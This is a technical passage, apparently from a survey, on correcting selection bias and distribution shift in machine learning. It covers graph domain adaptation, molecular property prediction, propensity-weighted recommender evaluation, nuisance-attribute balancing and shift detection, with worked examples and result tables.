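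The paper also states that the convolution always makes conditional shift worse if only the link ratio changes, but the formula does not support this. When δ = 0, its two terms are equal, so the shift is zero both before and after averaging. The best boundary between the classes stays at zero as long as links favour the same class in both graphs. Errors can still increase because the classes overlap more. If the ratio falls from 4:1 to 2:1, the error rises from 2.9% to 14.6%, while conditional shift by the paper's measure remains zero. This contradicts a corollary in the paper that the difference in error between the two graphs is always smaller than the conditional shift.

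When the ratio goes below 1:1, the more likely label changes for every node. The printed formula still gives zero, because it uses only the distance of each class mean from the boundary, not which side the mean is on. The theorem is therefore useful when features move, but it does not account for the swapped graphs, where the damage is greatest.

### Where matching representations helped and where it hurt

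In simulations, Zhu and colleagues trained models on block-model graphs with a link ratio of 5:1, then changed either the test graph's link ratio or its features. They compared a plain GCN with two alignment methods and with their own method, which uses optimal transport. One alignment method minimises the central moment discrepancy, as Shift-Robust GNN does. The other, CDAN, is a version of DANN whose domain classifier also receives the model's label predictions. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

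| Test graph | GCN | Moment matching | CDAN | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link ratio 5:1 | 94.9 | 97.9 | 96.0 | 98.4 |
| Link ratio 2:1 | 78.7 | 83.7 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Link ratio 1:1 | 62.6 | 66.0 | 62.7 | 68.1 |
| Features moved, δ = 0.5 | 80.2 | 96.2 | 79.0 | 97.4 |
| Features moved, δ = 1 | 56.8 | 80.1 | 55.5 | 94.0 |

Moment matching did better than the plain GCN in every row, including the one where neighbours carried no information about the class. It trailed transport by at most 2.2 points when the link ratio changed, but by 14 points when the features moved furthest. CDAN did slightly worse than no alignment in both tests with moved features. None of the link ratios was below 1:1, so these simulations do not include a reversal of the relation between neighbours and labels.

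Another set of simulations used versions of Cora and a product network. Every link in the training graphs joined nodes of the same class, and the share of such links in the test graph was lowered to as little as zero. The GCN's performance declined as expected, and transport reduced the decline more than moment matching or CDAN did.

They also ran tests on real citation networks from two sources, ACM and DBLP. In two tests, the training and test papers came from different sources. In the third, both came from ACM but from before and after 2010. The scores are micro-F1.

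| Method | ACM and DBLP, small | ACM, two periods | ACM and DBLP, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 68.1 | 78.8 | 81.1 |
| Moment matching | 75.5 | 79.4 | 75.2 |
| Kernel mean difference | 65.9 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| DANN | 70.1 | 79.6 | 81.6 |
| Transport | 78.5 | 80.3 | 82.5 |

On the large pair of networks, moment matching lowered the score from 81.1 to 75.2. The other two methods that match marginals raised it slightly, so conditional shift alone cannot explain the drop. On the small pair, moment matching instead raised the score by 7.4 points, while the kernel method lowered it by 2.2. The result of aligning the same two sets of papers evidently depends a lot on how the method measures distance and on how training goes.

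Alignment also helped on the clustered training labels from the PageRank sampler. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a small conditional shift in that setting, but they do not measure the shift directly, and the sampler probably creates some. Their method for reducing conditional shift scored 73.0 on PubMed, 3.6 points more than moment matching.

Their comparison includes Shift-Robust GNN's weights and penalty separately but not together. In the 2021 tests, with the same model and sampler, the complete method scored 0.9 points more than transport on Cora and 1.5 points more on Citeseer. Transport was better only on PubMed, by 1.7 points.

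### Transporting representations and labels together

Optimal transport pairs the nodes of one set with the nodes of the other so that the total cost of the pairs is as low as possible. In the method of Zhu and colleagues, the cost of pairing a labelled node i with an unlabelled node j is

α ‖z_i − z_j‖² + β ℓ(y_i, ŷ_j)

The first part is the squared distance between their representations. The second is the cross-entropy loss of the model's prediction for node j against the true label of node i. Training alternates between finding the pairing of nodes in a batch with the lowest total and changing the network to reduce that total. The aim is to place each node in the population near labelled nodes that share its predicted label.

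With β = 0, this is ordinary marginal alignment, and its scores were close to those of the other alignment methods. The researchers also tested α = 0, which makes the cost ignore where the nodes lie. Any set of confident predictions can then reduce the cost to zero if the predicted classes occur in the same proportions as the true classes in the biased set. This can help when the class proportions are equal, as in the block model. The researchers describe this version as minimising the estimated conditional shift, but it does not test whether P(Y|Z) has changed.

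The full method depends on most of the predicted labels being right. In the swapped graphs, the classifier predicts +1 for nodes near +0.6 in the population, so transport pairs them with labelled +1 nodes near +0.6. The transport cost is close to its minimum even though 97% of the predictions are wrong. The researchers' error bound allows for this because it includes the unknown joint error λ.

### Reweighting edges by class

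Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Re-weighting Improves Graph Domain Adaptation*, address what they call conditional structure shift, where the probability of a link between two nodes, given their classes, differs between the labelled graph and the population's graph. They reweight the links in the labelled graph to match the population's pattern.

The motivating case comes from the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists want to distinguish particles produced by the main collision from those produced by other collisions nearby, and they train models on simulations in which the number of other collisions may be wrong. Suppose a particle has one neighbour from the main collision and two from others. If there are many other collisions, their particles are everywhere, so two such neighbours are weak evidence that the particle also came from another collision. If there are few, the same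 two neighbours are much stronger evidence.

The proof that forced invariance can fail uses a block model with two classes, 0 and 1. Some nodes have missing features, and a classifier must predict their classes from their neighbours. With 500 nodes in each class, the block model's probabilities can be set to give these expected numbers.

| Node | Neighbours in class 0 | Neighbours in class 1 |
|---|---|---|
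| Class 0, biased graph | 50 | 50 |
| Class 1, biased graph | 50 | 25 |
| Class 0, population | 75 | 50 |
| Class 1, population | 50 | 50 |

A node with 50 neighbours from each class belongs to class 0 in the biased graph and class 1 in the population. Liu and colleagues proved that if a one-layer encoder shared by both graphs must produce the same distribution of representations in each, the error in the population is at least 25%. Without this requirement, there is an encoder whose error approaches zero as the graphs grow. The proof does not show how to find that encoder without labels.

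They also considered which layers of a network to align. If the final representations already have the same distribution in both graphs, aligning earlier layers too cannot lower the best achievable error.

Their remedy estimates how often each pair of classes is linked. For classes i and j, the link rate is

B_ij = (number of edges between them) / (n_i × n_j)

where n_i and n_j are the numbers of nodes in the two classes. When a node of class i in the biased graph averages its neighbours, each neighbour of class j gets a weight equal to the population's B_ij divided by the biased graph's B_ij. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how far to apply these weights.

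In the swapped graphs, links within a class get a weight of 0.25 and links between classes get 4. A +1 node's eight neighbours from its own class then count as two, and its two neighbours from the other class count as eight. This moves the average from +0.6 to −0.6, the same as in the population, where a classifier trained on these averages would be 97% accurate.

Calculating the population's link rates requires labels, so the method uses the model's predictions in their place. Nearly all of these predictions are wrong in the swapped graphs, but the method happens to work there because reversing every label does not change which links join nodes of the same class. If errors on linked nodes are independent, the predictions give an estimate that 77% of the population's links join different classes, close to the true 80%.

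This luck depends on the two classes being symmetrical. In the example with missing features, a classifier might learn from the biased graph to assign nodes with 50 neighbours in class 1 to class 0, and nodes with 25 to class 1. In the population, nodes of both classes have about 50 neighbours in class 1, so the classifier would assign all the nodes with missing features to class 0. The estimated link rates would then be wrong too.

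The method also assumes that the features within each class and the class proportions stay the same, and that all links between the same two classes can share one weight. Liu and colleagues leave combinations with other kinds of shift to later work, although they test the method together with adversarial alignment.

In a simulation with three classes, the probability of an edge within a class was 0.02 in both graphs. Between classes, it was 0.002 in the test graph and up to 0.016 in the training graph. With the largest difference, a GCN was 36.5% accurate without adaptation, 64.3% with DANN and 85.2% with reweighted edges. Aligning the marginals with DANN therefore helped, but much less than reweighting the edges.

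On real citation networks, DANN did worse than no adaptation in six of seven tests. The table shows percentage accuracy.

| Training and test papers | No adaptation | DANN | Reweighted edges | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM to DBLP | 62.5 | 59.0 | 70.2 | 66.6 |
| DBLP to ACM | 64.7 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| Cora, different words | 64.4 | 63.9 | 64.3 | 63.9 |
| Cora, different numbers of links | 53.3 | 49.6 | 55.3 | 52.7 |
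| Arxiv, trained on 2005 to 2007 | 28.1 | 24.3 | 28.5 | 24.4 |
| Arxiv, trained on 2011 to 2014 | 49.5 | 48.7 | 48.8 | 49.0 |
| Arxiv, different numbers of links | 57.4 | 56.1 | 57.5 | 56.4 |

Reweighting alone gained almost 8 points from ACM to DBLP and 2 points in one of the Cora tests, and changed little elsewhere. ACM and DBLP have by far the largest difference in link rates, which could explain the large gain but not why the gain from DBLP to ACM was only 0.4 points, since the researchers' measure of that difference is the same in both directions. In the particle data, the best version of the method gained 1.2 to 2.3 points over no adaptation when the number of other collisions changed.

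To get these results, the researchers also used the true labels of 20% of the population's nodes, both to choose the best model and to help estimate the link rates. A developer without these labels would have to estimate the rates entirely from predictions.

### Pairwise alignment

In 2024 Shikun Liu, Deyu Zou, Han Zhao and Pan Li extended the method to changes in class proportions. Their version, pairwise alignment, weights the edges and also weights the classes in the training loss.

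Suppose that in a block model, a node is four times as likely to link to a given node with the same label as to one with the other label. This ratio is the same in both graphs, but the share of positive nodes rises from 50% in the biased graph to 90% in the population. In the biased graph, 80% of a negative node's neighbours are also negative. In the population, only 0.1 × 4 / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1) = 31% are, because there are fewer negative nodes to link to. The link rates B_ij have not changed, so the 2023 weights would all be 1 and correct nothing.

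Pairwise alignment still has to estimate both kinds of weight without labels from the population. It also assumes that correcting the classes of nodes and neighbours is enough, which is false if the features within a class have also changed.

### Adding edges between the graphs

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object to reweighting because it alters the graph that has the labels. In *Bridging Source and Target Domains via Link Prediction for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on Graphs*, they keep that graph's existing links unchanged and add links between it and the population's graph, so that nodes in the population receive information from similar labelled nodes.

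They first show why they avoid marginal alignment. They generated two block-model graphs with the same link probabilities, 0.08 within a class and 0.02 between classes, but with class ratios of 3:1 in one and 1:3 in the other. They applied UDAGCN, a 2020 method that trains a graph network against a domain classifier. It gave many nodes in the population graph representations close to those of the opposite class in the biased graph. This happened because the label proportions again differed between the two graphs. With perfect alignment, the error rates on these graphs must add up to at least 0.5.

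Linking nodes with similar features across the graphs and averaging over neighbours once moved each class in the population towards the matching class in the biased graph. This demonstration only plots the representations and does not measure accuracy.

The full method predicts the new links from learned representations. A small network turns each representation into a vector, and the probability of a link rises with the inner product of two nodes' vectors. Because too many added links could make all nodes look alike, another loss term encourages the model to preserve what is distinctive about each node. Wang, Zhao and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on real data, including tests with unequal class proportions.

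The approach assumes that nodes that look similar across the graphs usually share a class. In the swapped graphs, this holds when nodes are compared by their own features, but the added links must also outweigh the existing ones. A +1 node in the population has ten neighbours whose features average −0.6. If it gains k neighbours with features like its own, the expected average becomes (k − 6)/(10 + k), which is positive only when k > 6. If the method predicts links from the neighbours' averages instead of the nodes' own features, it links +1 nodes to −1 nodes and reinforces the mistake.

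### Does conditional shift imply dependence between nodes?

A different proposal is to make nodes less dependent on one another. In *Enhancing Node-Level Graph Domain Adaptation by Alleviating Local Dependency*, Tai, Zou and Wang (2026, first published December 2025) begin with the same situation as the swapped graphs, where a node's own features relate to its label in the same way in both graphs, but the relation changes once its neighbours' features are included. They argue that this can happen only if the features of different nodes are dependent.

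The proof assumes the opposite, that all nodes' features are independent. Its next step is the claim that neighbours' features add no information about a node's label once the node's own features are known. P(Y|own features, neighbours' features) then equals P(Y|own features), which is the same in both graphs, so there is no conditional shift.

The middle step also assumes that the neighbours' features are independent of the node's features and label taken together. Suppose every node has one neighbour and all features are independent coin flips. In one graph, a node's label is 1 if its feature matches its neighbour's, and in the other it is 1 if they differ. The node's own feature gives no information about its label in either graph, so P(Y|own feature) is one half in both. But the same pair of features gives opposite labels in the two graphs, even though the features are independent.

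The argument works for graphs in which a neighbour's features depend only on its own class, as in the block model, where the features of linked nodes are correlated whenever the link ratio differs from 1:1. But this dependence does not imply conditional shift. Two graphs with a ratio of 4:1 both have dependent nodes, yet the relation between neighbours and labels is the same in each, and removing the dependence would remove useful information. In the swapped graphs, a model that ignores neighbours is 84% accurate in both, much better than 3% in the population but worse than the 97% a model can reach by using neighbours when their relation to labels is stable.

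Tai and colleagues also prove error bounds that get worse as nodes become more dependent. The part of the bound that reflects dependence shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2) for N independent nodes, but only to N^(−1/4) for nodes that depend on one another like neighbouring points in a grid. With 10,000 nodes, ignoring constants, that is 0.01 compared with 0.1. This part of the bound concerns how well a sample represents the biased graph. The distance between the graphs and the joint error are separate terms, so a model with perfectly independent representations could still fail under conditional shift.

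Their method replaces the usual graph convolution with small steps that reduce

½‖H − X‖² + (λ₁/2) tr(HᵀLH) + (λ₂/4)‖HHᵀ − I‖²

Each row of X holds a node's original features, the same row of H holds its new representation, and L encodes the links. The first term keeps the representation close to the original features, and the second makes linked nodes similar, as graph convolution does. The third term, which is new, becomes smaller as the representations of different nodes approach right angles, so it counteracts the second. The full model also contains graph transformer layers, which learn attention weights for each node's neighbours, and an adversarial network that aligns the marginals. The model therefore uses decorrelation in addition to marginal alignment.

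The researchers tested ten transfers between citation networks, between blogging networks and between two halves of PubMed. Their model had the highest micro-F1 in eight. On the transfer from DBLP to Citation, a third citation network, it scored 78.5, while UDAGCN, the method it builds on, scored 52.9.

The decorrelation term accounts for about 2 of the 26 points of that improvement, since the model still scored 76.5 with λ₂ set to zero and everything else unchanged. Across the six transfers between citation networks, the term added between 0.5 and 5.6 points, with an average of 2.3. Reducing dependence between nodes seems to help a little on these graphs, but the experiments do not show that it does so by reducing conditional shift.

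### The case for finer alignment

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Learning Adaptive Distribution Alignment with Neural Characteristic Function for Graph Domain Adaptation*. They argue that marginal alignment on graphs has worked less well than hoped because it is too coarse. In data on airports in the United States, Brazil and Europe, for example, the features that differ most vary from one pair of regions to another, so a method that always aligns the same properties will miss some of the largest differences.

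Their method, ADAlign, compares characteristic functions. For a single feature Z, the characteristic function at frequency t is

Ψ(t) = E[cos(tZ)] + i E[sin(tZ)]

where i is the square root of −1. Two distributions with the same characteristic function at every frequency are identical. With several features, t is a vector, and the function also captures how the features vary together. The version of the central moment discrepancy in Shift-Robust GNN treats each feature separately and so cannot do this.

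At each frequency, the loss combines the differences in the size and angle of Ψ between the two graphs. Shifting a whole distribution changes only the angle, while spreading it out tends to reduce the size. Since it is impossible to check every frequency, a second network learns to choose those where the graphs differ most, and the main network learns to reduce those differences. In tests on four transfers, this gave better results than using random frequencies or a fixed range of low or high ones.

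ADAlign had the highest micro-F1 in all 16 transfers between citation, airport, blogging and streaming networks. In the six transfers between citation networks, it beat a GCN without adaptation by 10 to 15 points. Between two blogging networks, it scored 55.1, compared with 23.2 for the GCN and 49.5 for the next best method. Careful marginal alignment is clearly useful on these benchmarks, and conditional shift does not prevent large gains.

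The paper's theory goes further than this evidence. Chen and colleagues state that the difference in error between the graphs is limited by the difference between their characteristic functions. One step of their proof contains the distance between each class's mean in the biased graph and its mean in the population. A later step replaces this distance with the difference between the marginal distributions, without justification. In the swapped graphs, the class means are 1.2 apart but the characteristic functions are the same at every frequency, so a method that compares the marginals will find no difference to correct, however finely it compares them.

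It is hard to tell from published scores which approach works best. Both 2026 papers test the transfer from DBLP to Citation, using networks with the same numbers of papers, but they report very different scores for some of the same methods.

| Method | Micro-F1 in the decorrelation paper | Micro-F1 in the ADAlign paper |
|---|---|---|
| GCN without adaptation | not reported | 66.8 |
| UDAGCN (2020) | 52.9 | 77.8 |
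| Reweighted edges (2023) | 58.9 | 57.6 |
| Pairwise alignment (2024) | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| A2GNN (2024) | 78.4 | 79.7 |
| Decorrelation (2026) | 78.5 | not reported |
| ADAlign (2026) | not reported | 81.8 |

The scores for UDAGCN, a marginal alignment method from 2020, differ by 25 points between the two papers. In the ADAlign paper, it is only 4 points behind the best method of 2026, while in the decorrelation paper it has one of the lowest scores. A2GNN, which processes the labelled and unlabelled graphs with different architectures, did well in both.

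Reweighted edges and pairwise alignment were designed for changes in how classes link, yet in the ADAlign paper both scored below the plain GCN on all six transfers between citation networks. Between the blogging networks they scored 40 to 43, well above the GCN's 23. The original tests of edge reweighting had true labels for a fifth of the population, but the later comparisons treat the population as unlabelled, so poor estimates of the link rates may be one reason for the low scores. Another may be that some of these graphs have little conditional shift to correct, which Tai and colleagues suggest after finding that DANN sometimes beat methods designed for such shift.

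## Debiasing molecules, ratings and balanced datasets

A molecule is also a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. But chemists usually want to predict a property of the whole molecule, such as its solubility, so each graph is a single case. The bias comes from how chemists choose which molecules to measure. They tend to avoid molecules that are toxic, expensive or hard to dissolve, and to favour those that resemble known drugs or suit their own laboratory's methods.

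### Choosing which molecules to measure

Liu and Kashima (2022), in *Chemical property prediction under experimental biases*, tested both kinds of alignment on this problem. Nobody knows exactly how chemists chose the molecules in public datasets, so Liu and Kashima simulated the selection. Their main dataset, QM9, has 134,000 small organic molecules with 12 properties each, which they treated as close to the natural range of such molecules. They set aside a random tenth as the unbiased set, then drew training molecules from the rest in four ways, with an average selection probability of 10%.

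| Molecules more likely to enter the training set | Accuracy of a classifier separating the two sets |
|---|---|
| Those with few atoms | 81% |
| Those with a small share of single bonds | 87% |
| Those with a large gap between two electron energy levels | 76% |
| Those with a high value of the property to be predicted | 79% |

For the weights, Liu and Kashima trained a graph neural network to estimate each molecule's propensity score, the probability that it enters the training data, and divided the molecule's loss by that score. For the balanced representation, they adapted counterfactual regression (CFR), a method for estimating treatment effects. It penalises the distance between the features of the two sets and also weights the training examples. They compared both methods with an uncorrected network over 30 random draws. They also ran three of the four schemes on three other datasets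 with one property each.

The weights significantly reduced the error for five of the QM9 properties under all four schemes, and for three more under three of the four. Results were mixed for the other four properties and for the three other datasets, with some significant increases in error. CFR did well on nearly all the properties where the weights had failed, but made no significant difference to four of the five where the weights had always helped. Liu and Kashima conclude that neither method is stable enough.

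They suggest that the corrections remove information that separates the two sets, even when it also predicts the property. This could explain why CFR failed to improve four of the properties. All four measure a molecule's total energy, which depends heavily on the number and kinds of its atoms. If selection favours small molecules, the penalty discourages the network from keeping information about size. The explanation fits the weighting method less well, because weighting an example removes nothing from its input.

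The weights in CFR also correct less than importance weights would. Suppose the two sets are equally large, as they nearly are for QM9. Importance weighting would give a molecule with a 90% probability of coming from the training set a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, and one with a 10% probability a weight of 9. CFR uses the inverse of the probability, which gives 1.11 and 10. The second molecule therefore counts 9 times as much as the first, instead of 81 times. CFR's weights make the training data resemble a mixture of the two sets.

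Under the first two schemes, selection depends only on the graph, so P(Y|X) stays the same. Selecting on the property itself also leaves P(Y|X) unchanged to the extent that the graph determines the property, because QM9 has one fixed value of each property per molecule. The main problem is then that the sample has few molecules with low values. In further runs predicting the dipole moment, neither correction clearly helped on those molecules.

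### Publishing only high results

Because laboratory measurements contain error, selecting on the measured result changes P(Y|X). Suppose three compounds have true values of 5, 6 and 7. Laboratories measure each one equally often, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.5, and publish only results above 6.

| True value | Share of results published | Average published result |
|---|---|---|
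| 5 | 2.3% | 6.19 |
| 6 | 50% | 6.40 |
| 7 | 97.7% | 7.03 |

The average published result is 6.81, while the true average is 6. Weighting the three compounds equally lowers the published average to 6.54, but the average for each compound stays too high. The compound with the largest error also gets the largest weight, 43 times the smallest. Hein identified this problem with importance weights.

Liu and Kashima name publication decisions as a source of bias, but their simulations do not include measurement error. Their propensity model uses only the molecules' structures, so it could not correct for publication decisions that depend on the measured results, though adding the unpublished results could.

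### Ratings that depend on what people like

A recommender system predicts how much users would like each item from the ratings they have already given. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports a 2006 survey of 5,400 users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, about how often they rated the songs they heard. For songs they loved, 94% answered "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. About 65% said that their preferences affected whether they rated a song.

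Each user then rated ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000. Ratings of 4 and 5 were many times rarer among these than among the ratings users had chosen to give. Marlin and colleagues had both kinds of rating for about 1,700 user-song pairs, and the two mostly agreed. The gap therefore came mainly from which songs people rated, not how they rated them. LaunchCast contributed to the gap by letting users steer their stations towards music they liked.

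Selection of this kind can make a bad predictor look better than a good one. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) built a complete table of film ratings and revealed 5% of it. A rating of 4 or 5 was four times as likely to be revealed as a 3, and 64 times as likely as a 1. The paper then compared two sets of predictions with the same number of mistakes. One predicted 5 for some films that users would rate 1, and the other predicted 5 for some that users would rate 4. The first set was worse but looked better on the revealed ratings, because few of the 1s were revealed.

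| Mistake | True average error | Estimate from revealed ratings | Estimate with propensity weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting 5 instead of 1 | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Predicting 5 instead of 4 | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The weighted estimate divides the error on each revealed rating by that rating's propensity, the probability that it was revealed, and averages over the whole table. The estimate is correct here because Schnabel and colleagues set the propensities themselves.

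Their simulated users rarely rate films they dislike, but LaunchCast users said they often rated songs they hated. The simulation in *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* (2026) makes very high and very low ratings more likely to appear than moderate ones.

### Why user and item features are not enough

On a real service, someone has to estimate the propensities, usually by using features of the user and the item, such as age and genre, to predict whether a rating exists. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) still defines propensities this way when it describes the standard methods.

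Suppose there are 10,000 user-song pairs, and the user would like the song in 2,000 of them. Users rate 10% of the songs they like and 2% of those they dislike. The data then contain 200 likes and 160 dislikes, so 56% of the ratings are likes, compared with 20% of all pairs. Dividing each count by its true propensity recovers the totals for all pairs, 200/0.1 = 2,000 likes and 160/0.02 = 8,000 dislikes.

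Now suppose the recorded features predict neither what people like nor what they rate. The propensity given the features is then 3.6% for every pair. This average is correct, but dividing by it gives every rating the same weight, so the share of likes stays at 56%. Better features would remove the bias only if, among pairs with the same features, liking a song no longer affected the chance of rating it.

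Li, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations*, give the size of the bias as a covariance:

bias = Cov((o − p)/p, e)

Here o is 1 if the rating exists and 0 if not, p is the propensity given the features, and e is the prediction error. In the example, a model that predicts that everyone likes everything is wrong for 80% of pairs. Weighting the observed errors by 1/0.036 gives an estimate of 44%. The covariance is the estimate minus the true error rate, 0.44 − 0.80 = −0.36.

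They prove a similar result for doubly robust estimation, which also predicts the error for every pair and uses the weighted ratings to correct those predictions. This method normally works if either of its two models is right, but here it can fail even if both are right given the features.

### Using a few random ratings

A small random sample of ratings can supply what the features lack. By Bayes' rule, the propensity of a rating with value r is

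P(rated | r) = P(r | rated) × P(rated) / P(r)

The ordinary data give the first two factors, and the random sample gives P(r). For likes in the example, the result is 0.556 × 0.036 / 0.2 = 0.1, which is the true propensity. On a five-point scale, the random sample is only needed to estimate five proportions, so it can be small.

Schnabel and colleagues used 2,700 of the random LaunchCast ratings to estimate propensities and tested on the remaining 51,300. Weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. They also paid 290 people to shop for a coat in a simulated online store, then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. For the coat data, they estimated propensities from features alone, and weighting reduced the error only from 1.202 to 1.093. The datasets differ in too many other ways for these results to show which way of estimating propensities works better.

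The rating-based formula assumes that selection depends only on the rating, which is label shift again. It therefore gives the same propensity to a frequently played hit and an obscure song if the user likes them equally.

Correcting the level of predicted ratings may not improve recommendations, which depend on the order of the songs. Li and colleagues measured ranking on the LaunchCast data by the area under the ROC curve, and found that an unweighted model scored 0.727 and a propensity-weighted one 0.723. If selection depends only on whether a user likes a song, it multiplies the odds of liking by the same factor for every song, which leaves that order unchanged.

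Li and colleagues also use random ratings in training. They choose weights for the self-selected ratings so that the model's weighted error on them equals its average error on the random ones. They added this to AutoDebias, an earlier method that uses random ratings only to tune its propensity and error models. The score rose from 0.741 to 0.749 for songs and from 0.766 to 0.772 for coats, which are small gains. Training on the random ratings alone scored below 0.6 on both, because there were so few. Many sets of weights can make the two averages equal, so a match doesn't guarantee that each rating has the right weight.

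Random ratings are expensive, and users have to sit through songs they dislike. *PUID* (Li, 2026) does without them by assuming a limit on how far each user-item pair's propensity can be from the one its features imply, and training for the worst case within that limit, much as Sahoo and colleagues did for surveys. The limit is tighter for pairs where features predict well which items a user encounters. But poor prediction is not evidence of a hidden cause. If a service chose songs by tossing a coin, no feature would predict the choice, and nothing hidden would affect both the choice and the rating.

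### Balancing a nuisance attribute

Developers sometimes change the dataset to prevent a model from using a misleading cue. For example, polar bears usually appear on snow in wildlife photographs, so a model may learn to recognise the snow. In this part of the section, Z stands for such a nuisance attribute, not a learned representation. Joint balancing weights each example by P(Y)P(Z)/P(Y, Z), which makes Y and Z independent in the training data.

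*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model's predictions can still depend on Z. In a version of the paper's example, the single input X is 1 with probability 0.9 if Y or Z (or both) is 1, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. A balanced dataset of 400 cases looks like this.

| Y | Z | Cases with X = 1 | Cases with X = 0 |
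|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 90 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 |

Of the 280 cases with X = 1, 180 have Y = 1, so the best prediction is 0.643. Of the 120 with X = 0, 20 have Y = 1, so the best prediction is 0.167. X is 1 in 90% of cases with Z = 1 and in half of those with Z = 0, so the mean predictions are 0.60 and 0.40, even though exactly half of each group has Y = 1. If the model predicts Y = 1 whenever its output is above 0.5, it misclassifies 90% of the cases with Y = 0 and Z = 1, but only 10% of those with Y = 0 and Z = 0.

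The difficulty arises because X mixes Y and Z, which makes them dependent once X is known. Among cases with X = 1, Y is 1 for 50% of those with Z = 1 and 90% of those with Z = 0. This is not conditional shift. If the population is balanced in the same way, P(Y|X) is the same in both sets and the model has learned it exactly, so more labelled cases from the population would not change its predictions.

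Conditional shift does arise if Y and Z are related in the population. Suppose half of all cases in the population are still positive, but Z = 1 for 90% of the negative cases. The true probability of Y = 1 given X = 1 falls from 0.643 to 0.52, and the model's accuracy falls from 70% to 54%. Balancing the training data did not protect the model against this change in the relation between Y and Z.

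### When balancing works

Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing works if the input has separate parts for the label Y and the nuisance Z. The part that carries the label must be independent of Z given Y, and the rest of the input must be independent of Y and of that first part given Z.

They tested this by training networks to tell small MNIST digits from large ones. The nuisance was a coloured strip of noise at the top of each image. The table gives overall accuracy and accuracy for the worst combination of label and nuisance, both on test images where the nuisance was unrelated to the label.

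| Training data | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Colour related to the label, not balanced | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| The same task, balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Balanced, but a green cross is also related to the label | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Balanced, but the colour depends on Y or Z, as in the example | 67.2% | 0.0% |

The zero in the last row is probably because the network learned that one of the two colours rules out label 1. In training, that colour appeared only when both Y and Z were 0. If test images with label 1 have that colour, the network gets them all wrong, even though the digit is visible.

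Balancing can also interfere with other remedies. In a test on Amazon reviews, the text influenced whether readers found a review helpful, and the nuisance was a set of artificial changes to common words. Before balancing, the useful content of the text was independent of these changes, so a penalty could make the predictions independent of them too without losing that content. Balancing made the content and the changes dependent on each other, so the same penalty then removed useful information.

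Balancing only the labels can make the nuisance Z less balanced. Suppose 100 of 400 cases are positive, all with Z = 1, and 100 of the 300 negative cases also have Z = 1, so half of all cases have Z = 1. Giving the two labels equal total weight raises that share to two thirds.

### Making predictions independent of the nuisance

An alternative is to penalise any dependence between predictions and the nuisance during training. Requiring complete independence is usually too strict when Y and Z are related in the training data, just as exact alignment is when two sets have different label proportions. In *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021) proved that, for linear relationships, the best classifier violates complete independence but satisfies the weaker condition that predictions are independent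 of the nuisance among cases with the same label.

Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2026), in *DISCO*, use this weaker condition for tasks where the label causes the input, as a disease causes changes in a brain scan. They penalise a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships, and their faster version uses memory that grows with the square of the batch size instead of its cube. Across six datasets, it matched or outperformed existing methods.

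In the example with 400 cases, the penalty would reveal the problem but could not solve it, because X is the only input and its distribution among negative cases depends on Z. Only a constant prediction satisfies the condition. The coloured digits are easier because a network can ignore the colour and use the shape. When Schrouff and colleagues added a similar penalty to the network in the last row of the table, accuracy in the worst group improved markedly.

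The penalty also requires overlap between labels and nuisance values. If every bear in the data is on snow, the data cannot separate bears from snow, and the balancing weights do not exist. Someone must also have recorded the nuisance, and Kavak and colleagues acknowledge that a model can remain biased through unrecorded attributes. On the digits, the green cross biased the model in this way, and the penalty lowered accuracy in the worst group to chance. Schrouff and colleagues think the network had come to rely entirely on the cross.

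## What labels from the unbiased set reveal

Alignment assumes that P(Y|X) is the same in the biased set and the population. Checks that use only inputs cannot test this assumption.

### Checks that need no labels

Unlabelled inputs are enough to measure the distance between the two input distributions. A two-sample test calculates how unlikely the difference between two samples would be if both came from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting shifts on several datasets. Two-sample tests worked best when a pre-trained classifier first reduced each input to a few numbers. Domain classifiers helped to show what had changed and whether the change was harmful.

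A domain classifier also gives a rough check of overlap. If it assigns a case a probability near 1 of coming from the population, the biased set probably contains few cases like it. The effective sample size measures how much information would remain after reweighting.

All three checks can give perfect results even when P(Y|X) has changed. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) gives the example of a model that predicts whether flu patients will recover or have complications. Later, doctors start to count more outcomes as complications. If the patients are otherwise the same, the inputs match, overlap is complete and every importance weight is 1, but some of the model's predictions are now wrong.

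Checking the label proportions as well would not be enough. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) describes a synthetic dataset in which each row gets a label generated for another row, chosen at random. The inputs and labels each have the right distribution, but the relation between them is gone.

Input tests detect some changes in the labels indirectly. When researchers remove most of the pictures of one class, for instance, the mix of pictures changes too. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which repeated the experiments of Rabanser and colleagues, gives this as the reason the tests detect such shifts.

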